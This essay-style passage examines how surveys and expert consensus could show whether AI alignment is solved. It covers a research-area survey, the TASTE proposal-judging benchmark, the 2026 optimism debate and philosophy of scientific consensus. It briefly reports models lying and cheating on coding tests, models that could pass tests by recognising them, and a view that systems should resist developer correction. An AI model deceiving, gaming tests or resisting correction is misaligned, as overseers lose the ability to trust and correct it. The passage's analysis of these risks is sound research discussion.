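Between December 2024 and March 2025, a survey team invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Respondents chose the subjects they knew and gave each area two ratings from 1 to 5. The "importance" rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The "tractability" rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over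 two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

Only 53 people answered, about 10%, and the average area received roughly five ratings. Research on predicting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first. Three people gave it an average importance of 5, and four gave it an average tractability of 4.25, for a score of 21.25. If one of the three had rated its importance 4, the score would have been 19.83 and the area would have come third. A rating of 3 would have put it sixth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

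The survey's measure of disagreement is more useful than its ranking. For each area the team calculated the variance, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. A variance of 0 means that everyone gave the same rating, and ratings spread evenly over the whole scale from 1 to 5 would have a variance of about 2. These four areas show how much the spread differed:

| Research area | People rating importance | Average importance | Variance of importance | Variance of tractability |
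|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities in models | 16 | 4.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 8 | 4.38 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 7 | 3.43 | 2.95 | 2.17 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | — | 2.63 | 2.97 |

The second and third rows both concern interpretability. Respondents mostly agreed that researchers should check whether interpretability methods work and put them to use. They were deeply split on feature and circuit analysis, a leading approach in which researchers try to identify the parts of a network that represent a concept or carry out a computation. As in Singapore, people agreed that a question was worth studying but disagreed about a particular way of answering it. The samples are small, and different people may have rated the two areas, but the gap in variance is very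 large.

Respondents also agreed more about evaluating and monitoring models than about building safeguards into them. By the team's classification, all five areas with the least disagreement involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. AE Studio's respondents also rated evaluations highly. One possible reason is that someone who thinks a model is dangerous and someone who thinks it is safe may both want to test it, each expecting the result to support them.

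The team mainly invited people whose papers were cited as examples of the research areas, so many respondents probably rated their own specialty. Because the survey was anonymous, no one could check whether they favoured it. The ranking also leaves out 29 areas that received too few ratings, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Their absence reflects who answered the survey and isn't evidence that experts considered those subjects unimportant.

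O'Brien and colleagues also call it a strong signal for funders that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area highly on both scales. The signal is weaker than it sounds, because people who were free to choose their own subjects would rarely consider all of them unimportant or hopeless. Each of the 52 could also have had a different area in mind.

### Choosing between two proposals

Funders usually choose between specific projects and rarely have to decide whether a whole area such as interpretability is worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often safety researchers agree on which project is better. Its purpose was to test whether AI models can judge research proposals, which required human judgements as an answer key.

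Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 proposals for short empirical projects, all written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

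| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| "Strong" confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| "Strong" confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final benchmark | 77% |

Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It helped only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence afterwards. A co-author confirmed this in the study's LessWrong comments.

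The 77% therefore doesn't measure how often safety researchers agree about research. The benchmark includes only confident judgements made after discussion, in which the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. To estimate agreement, the team compared other researchers' scores for the two proposals, which sometimes came from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

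Researchers' judgements can be useful even when agreement is low. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better and that each researcher independently identifies it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If each is right 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time. Even at 53% agreement, each could be right about 62% of the time. A funder could then do noticeably better by following the majority of nine researchers than by asking one. This assumes that one proposal is better, which may not be true when the two are of similar quality.

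The conditions also made agreement difficult. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and some proposals were outside their specialties. More time would presumably have resolved some disagreements. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. About a third came from misreading a proposal, finding it confusing or not knowing about earlier work.

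Other disagreements would remain after a careful reading. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Experiments could eventually settle many of these. In another 21% they gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. They could agree on every fact about a proposal and still disagree about whether a small chance of an important result is better than a large chance of a minor one.

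## What these instruments could show about alignment being solved

If a government banned superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, it might one day have to decide how much weight to give a survey in which most alignment researchers called the problem solved. Nobody has yet asked researchers directly whether it is solved. AE Studio asked whether research was on track, ESPAI asked how important and how hard Russell's problem was, and the organisers of the 2026 summit asked where additional effort should go.

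### What "solved" could mean

Someone who calls alignment solved may mean only that today's models mostly behave as their developers and users intend. They may instead mean that researchers know a method that will also work on systems more capable than people, or that the remaining risk is low enough for companies to proceed.

Developers can test how today's models behave, but they can only predict whether a method will work on more capable systems that nobody has built. Whether the risk is "low enough" depends partly on how much danger society should accept, and alignment researchers have no special authority on that.

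Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit a researcher to the others. She may think no known method will work on superhuman systems and still accept the risk, because she expects to find one in time. Another researcher may trust a method but not the companies that would have to apply it.

A single yes-or-no question would merge these separate claims. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers think today's models behave well, 40 think a known method will work on superhuman systems, and 25 think the risk is acceptable. If half of them read "Is alignment solved?" as a question about today's models and half as one about superhuman systems, about 60% will say yes, which doesn't match the support for any of the three claims. If a popular, well-behaved chatbot then led three quarters of them to think of today's models, the result would rise to about 70%, even though nobody's views on the three claims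 had changed.

### The dispute in 2026

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. A month earlier Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his job in AI safety. He thought current strategies would be enough, so he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes both events and the case against such optimism.

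The optimists' argument is partly about how developers train models. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system human values. Language models start by training on vast amounts of human writing, so they learn a lot about what people value.

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, defended a stronger version in davidad and Alfour's dialogue *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026). He accepts that an AI could be a brilliant strategist with no moral sense, but he thinks that the most efficient way to become a good strategist involves learning nearly all human concepts, and that this makes alignment "much much easier" than he had believed. Gabriel Alfour answered that neither people nor language models have yet discovered a natural concept of what it means to be good. In Vals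 and davidad's dialogue *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Dalrymple said he found it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

The training argument is good evidence that a model can understand what people want, but weaker evidence that it will act accordingly. A con artist also understands other people's values very well, and a better understanding of human values would help a misaligned model look aligned.

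Garriga-Alonso is optimistic for a different reason. He writes that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK", because training is expensive, progress has been smooth, and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. This argument depends on developers noticing the failures, so it would no longer hold if models became good at hiding misbehaviour before anyone learned to detect it.

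Many people who deny that alignment is solved agree with the optimists about existing models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability.

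Early in 2026, Leike said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. Models have become much more capable since. In *Alignment is not solved*, he points out that even the progress so far was not guaranteed. Among the first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests. Leike still thinks the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

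One reader of Hubinger's post objected that it gives too little weight to a failed prediction. The reader argued that before 2020 pessimists expected artificial intelligence to look like ruthless optimisation, whereas today's systems look much more human. That should lower confidence in the pessimists' theory, but how much depends on whether the theory predicted ruthlessness at today's level of ability or only at a much higher one.

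Others doubt that companies will do what is needed. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible only with regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

Asked whether alignment is solved, Hubinger and Russell would presumably both answer "no", and Garriga-Alonso might well answer "yes". These answers would not show that Hubinger agrees with Garriga-Alonso about today's models, or that Hubinger and Russell have different reasons for answering "no".

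Dalrymple has since lowered his estimate again, to under 5%, in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Alignment with Awakening*). He has long probed new models for wisdom, and in 2025 they began to answer well. But he describes this evidence as so informal that he "can't even transfer" it, and he urges people to try the models for themselves. Other researchers therefore can't check his main reason for changing his mind.

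Dalrymple's figure also measures something different from ESPAI's. He considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. ESPAI's extinction question includes severe and permanent disempowerment, so a respondent who shared his forecast but thought the outcome terrible would have to give a probability near 100%.

Dalrymple also uses "aligned" in his own way. He objects to training AI systems to accept whatever corrections people make to them, and wants systems wise enough to refuse harmful uses. He might consider a system that resisted its developer for good moral reasons a success, but it would be misaligned if alignment means doing what developers and users intend.

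### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Even researchers who understood a question the same way could agree for bad reasons. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that outsiders should infer knowledge from a consensus only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees.

One condition is that the people who agree share standards of evidence and basic terms. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still use the same equations, so they agree on its predictions. Miller contrasts this with the consensus document from a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo. According to a study he cites, delegates could all accept the document because terms such as "reproductive rights" could be interpreted in different ways.

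Agreement about alignment would currently look more like Cairo. Researchers have no equations that define an aligned system, and the 2026 Singapore text leaves the definition open. They also trust different kinds of evidence. Dalrymple relies on long conversations with models, while others want controlled tests or an account of what happens inside the network. Agreement that alignment had been solved would not mean much until researchers decided what counts as success.

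Miller also requires that several kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and that nobody ignores or suppresses contrary evidence. If a biologist sees the same pattern under several types of microscope, it is probably not caused by a flaw in one of them. In alignment, the comparable evidence could come from behavioural tests, interpretability, attacks by outsiders, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study the problem and test remedies.

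The number of tests matters less than whether they could all miss a dangerous model for the same reason. A model that recognises when someone is testing it could pass fifty behavioural tests and still be dangerous. A method that read the model's goals from its internal workings might also fail, but probably for a different reason, so it would add more evidence than a fifty-first behavioural test.

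Finally, the group should be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several independent kinds of study. If it emerged that tobacco companies had helped fund every study, knowledge would no longer be the best explanation for the agreement. AI companies employ many leading alignment researchers, control access to the most capable models and would profit enormously from a finding that alignment is solved. Their researchers could be honest and still be misled, because an employer decides which experiments get computing power and which results it publishes. A convincing consensus would have to span several countries and include academics, government scientists and people with no financial stake in the companies.

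Even a diverse group can agree on a mistake, because different biases can push people towards the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. Alignment researchers' hopes for their own methods, their employers' revenue and the polite output of current chatbots could similarly combine to produce a mistaken consensus that alignment is solved.

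Experts sometimes pretend to agree. Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, recounts how the US National Academy of Sciences asked geneticists in the 1950s to advise on safe levels of radiation. Their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a thousand, but the final report claimed "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". According to Miller, the geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Alignment researchers could also have motives to feign agreement, whether by hiding doubts to protect a product launch or by hiding optimism to protect their funding.

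### Ninety-five percent

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, proposes a test that does not require judging the evidence. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a "scientific fact" and that community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned.

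The claim that today's models mostly behave as intended might one day pass this test. The same claim about more capable systems probably couldn't pass before those systems exist, because a careful scientist would call it a forecast even if she were confident in it. A government that waited for the claim to meet Vickers's standard might therefore get its answer too late for the decision it wanted help with.

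A literal 95% is also harder to reach than it sounds. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a June 2023 survey that asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Only 93.2% of the 6,807 who answered agreed. Among physicists the figure was 93.5%, so lack of expertise wasn't the reason. Vickers's team suggests that some scientists object on principle to calling anything "beyond reasonable doubt", some enjoy being contrary, and others clicked carelessly. One participant explained that a virus triggers the disease but lifestyle and other illnesses also help cause it.

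As a check, surveyors could add a statement that hardly anyone doubts to a survey on alignment. If 93% agreed with that statement, 90% agreement that alignment had been solved would be impressive, and 100% would be unrealistic.

The COVID-19 survey also found less agreement among people who replied late. Agreement stood at 95.2% halfway through, but it was only about 89% among the 2,302 people who answered after that. If people who never reply resemble those who reply late, the true level of agreement would be lower than the survey's overall figure.

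### What a conference could settle

If a conference announced that alignment was solved, the philosopher Miriam Solomon would probably ask what researchers had believed beforehand. According to Wilde's review, *Miriam Solomon's Making Medical Knowledge*, her 2015 book on medicine argues that consensus conferences have usually taken place after the controversy was over. She regards them as rituals for communicating results with authority. A conference can't settle a question while the evidence is still contentious, and researchers don't need one to settle it once they agree.

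Stegenga says such a conference should consider all the available evidence, judge it by several criteria (such as relevance and freedom from bias), and narrow the range of opinion. He thinks conferences do the last of these least well. In 2006 Canada's public health agency brought together virologists, doctors, epidemiologists and occupational health experts to settle whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. They spent two days criticising one another's evidence without reaching agreement. Similar meetings in the United States, in the United Kingdom and at the World Health Organization also failed to settle the question.

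Participants in a meeting can limit the evidence they accept instead of narrowing their disagreement. At the influenza meeting, some doctors called the clinical evidence "scarce and unconvincing" and pointed out that there were no randomised trials, which would have been unethical to run. An alignment conference could stall in the same way if some participants accepted only mathematical proof and others only the behaviour of existing models.

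Wilde thinks Solomon underrates how much a conference panel might help to judge whether a drug that worked in a trial will also work in a different population. Solomon answers that the experts who assembled the evidence can do this more easily. Alignment researchers face a very similar problem when they ask whether results from today's models will hold for more capable ones. A panel could list the differences that matter, such as a new ability to recognise tests, and identify which results each would undermine. That would be more useful than a vote. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, though, because doctors can try the drug on a few patients from the new population, while nobody can yet test a superhuman system.

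Solomon has also argued that group deliberation often suppresses dissent. Deborah Tollefsen's reply, *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork*, is more hopeful, based on small research teams. Whoever is right, organisers can guard against suppressed dissent by collecting everyone's private estimate before the discussion and publishing the spread. In the radiation case, this would have exposed the disagreement at once.

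### How much a hundred opinions are worth

People who read the same papers, work for the same few companies and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) thinks longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, may have become less worried about extinction partly because alignment looks more promising. But she also sees plausible sociological reasons for the change, so she is unsure how much it should change her own view.

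A standard formula shows how much shared error can matter. Suppose that *n* researchers each estimate some quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two researchers have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

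*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation between errors | 10 researchers | 100 researchers | 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, 100 people's opinions count as about 4.8 independent ones, and adding 900 similar people would barely raise that number. Adding a second group of 100 whose errors were unrelated to the first group's would double it to 9.6. This is a mathematical version of Miller's case for diversity. Nobody has measured the correlation for alignment researchers, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

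Some well-known theorems about voting imply that a large enough group is practically infallible. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. In *Social Epistemology*, Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the conclusion that "huge groups are infallible" to inappropriate premises. The table shows how much the majority's accuracy depends on whether errors are independent.

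Bayes' rule converts agreement among researchers into a probability that alignment is solved. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To use invented numbers, suppose an official starts with a 20% probability that alignment is solved, or odds of 0.25. Suppose also that researchers would have a 70% chance of agreeing it was solved if that were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. The ratio is then 7, so their agreement raises the odds to 1.75, or a probability of 64%. If the chance of agreement when alignment was not solved were 35% instead, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise only to 33%.

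Correlated errors can explain the whole difference between those two results. Suppose one researcher is 1.5 times as likely to say "yes" if alignment is solved as if it isn't. If a hundred independent researchers all said yes, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, which would leave no room for doubt. If their errors are correlated enough that they count as only 4.8 independent opinions, the ratio is about 7. At a correlation of 0.6, they count as 1.7 opinions, and the ratio is about 2. Using the effective number of opinions as an exponent is a rough shortcut, but it shows how much a simple head count could overstate the evidence.

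Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind about which is true. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote an introduction to Dalrymple's interview for The Cognitive Revolution. The model agreed with one of his arguments, but added that it would be expected to agree whether models had grasped something real about goodness or merely reflected what wise-sounding people approve of.

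Agreement among researchers should also be stronger evidence for some meanings of "solved" than for others. Agreement that today's models behave well is strong evidence, because if the models often acted against their users, many people would notice and researchers would be unlikely to agree. But if current methods were going to fail only on much more capable systems, researchers might see the same reassuring results today as if the methods were sound. Their agreement about superhuman systems would therefore be weak evidence until they had tests that could reveal such a failure.

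### Does safety need more agreement than danger?

Disagreement among experts is enough to refute the claim that experts are confident AI is safe. Supporting the claim takes far more, and even a favourable majority may not be enough. Suppose that 80% of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 20% put it at 20%. An outsider who trusts them all equally should put the risk at about 4%, even though most of the researchers put it far lower.

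The argument for requiring stronger evidence of safety than of danger depends on the stakes. Let *G* be the gain from going ahead now if the system is safe, *L* the loss if it is not, and *p* the probability that it is not. Going ahead is better than waiting only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so *p* must be below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the limit is 10%, and someone who accepted Dalrymple's 5% could proceed. If the loss would be 999 times the gain, the limit is 0.1%. Starting from a 20% prior that the system is safe, agreement would have to be almost 4,000 times likelier under safety than under danger to bring *p* down to 0.1%.

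There are several arguments against the higher bar. The same division among experts also undermines confident predictions of doom. The worried minority may be large only because worried people go into the field, and if so, weighting all respondents equally exaggerates the risk. Waiting also does harm, for instance by prolonging diseases that a safe system might have helped to cure. And a rule that blocks any technology over which experts seriously disagree could block nearly all of them, since experts seldom agree about new technologies.

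These objections are right about belief. Officials should revise their estimates as readily on evidence that AI is safe as on evidence that it is dangerous. The asymmetry belongs in the decision, where it depends on how bad and how permanent the loss would be. People who accept the same probability can still disagree about *G* and *L*, which is another reason to ask researchers separately how large they think the risk is and whether they would accept it.

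### A better instrument

Surveyors could build a much better instrument from existing parts. They would first publish the sampling frame, before anyone answered. It might contain everyone who had published alignment research at named venues in the previous three years, the safety staff of listed companies and government institutes, and a random sample of other machine-learning authors for comparison. The surveyors should report each group's results separately, and both optimists and pessimists should help choose the venues.

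Each meaning of "solved" needs its own question. The following wordings are only a first draft:

| Claim | Question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models behave as intended | In what share of long tasks does the best public model seriously violate its user's or developer's instructions? | Which test result would make you double your answer? |
| A known method will work on more capable systems | How likely is it that methods already published would keep a system that outperforms experts at nearly every task from pursuing goals its developers did not intend? | Which experiment would halve your answer? |
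| The risk is low enough to proceed | If a company built that system next year with those methods, how likely is human extinction, and how likely is permanent loss of human control without extinction? | What is the highest probability of each that you would accept, and why? |

Coda Story recounts that in an early pilot, Vickers asked academics a question that set off a debate about whether grass really has a colour or people merely perceive light of a certain wavelength, and the survey data were nearly worthless. The word "aligned" leaves at least as much room for argument, so the team should try out the questions on a few dozen people first.

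The COVID-19 survey had a response rate of 34%, more than twice that of ESPAI in 2023. Scientists received a short e-mail from someone at their own institution and had to rate a single statement, which took about ten seconds. A survey that short can't collect people's reasons, so surveyors could send everyone the main questions and invite a few hundred people, chosen at random, to take a longer, well-paid version with follow-up questions.

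Answers have to be confidential, and a body independent of the AI companies should collect them. A researcher who thought her employer's safety methods would fail might not say so under her own name if she feared losing her job. To prevent anyone from working out an individual's answer, Vickers's team excluded any field with fewer than ten scientists at an institution and, once the survey closed, deleted the codes that showed who had voted. Small safety teams would need the same protection.

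The follow-up questions matter most when the survey is repeated. Suppose a respondent says that a certain experimental result would halve her estimate, and an experiment then produces that result, but her estimate does not change. She may have a good explanation, and the surveyors should ask for it. If hardly anyone changes their estimate after the results they named come in, then evidence is not driving their opinions, whichever side they are on. In each round, the team should also collect estimates before and after respondents read one another's reasons.

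Finally, the organisers should publish the dissent with the headline result. Those who disagree could write a short statement in their own words, to appear next to the percentages and the number of people who declined to take part. Readers could then see whether the dissenters had many different worries or all expected the same failure.

### Reading the evidence directly, and the problem of holdouts

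For today's models, effort is mostly better put into testing than into surveying researchers. A test that catches a model deceiving its users is more useful than a thousand opinions, and a survey should not outrank good measurements. But when the question is about systems that don't exist yet, somebody has to judge whether the test results will carry over, and most officials can't do so alone.

Vickers goes to the opposite extreme, advising outsiders to look only at what scientists agree on. That seems unwise for alignment, where the community is young and many of its members work for companies with a stake in the answer. Solomon offers a better compromise in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, treating expert agreement as useful but fallible and arguing that laypeople can and should examine how experts reached it. An official who can't evaluate an interpretability paper can still find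 out who paid for it, whether outsiders repeated the experiment and what the critics said.

A more practical worry is that requiring consensus would give a few holdouts a veto. Some pessimists may never accept that a superhuman system is safe, and a rival company's staff might have reasons to delay a competitor. This would be a serious flaw if consensus meant unanimity. Miller points out that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will almost never accept it. The chance of that is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 will accept it is about 97%. He also notes that it is fair to speak of a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists still deny it.

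A threshold below unanimity removes the veto, but holdouts should still be heard because they can be right, as Marshall was about ulcers. A government could set the threshold for each claim before the survey and require the company that wants to proceed to answer every published objection in writing. An objector who named a specific test could then force the company to run it or explain why it wouldn't. Objectors who couldn't name any evidence that would change their minds would still have one vote each, like everyone else.
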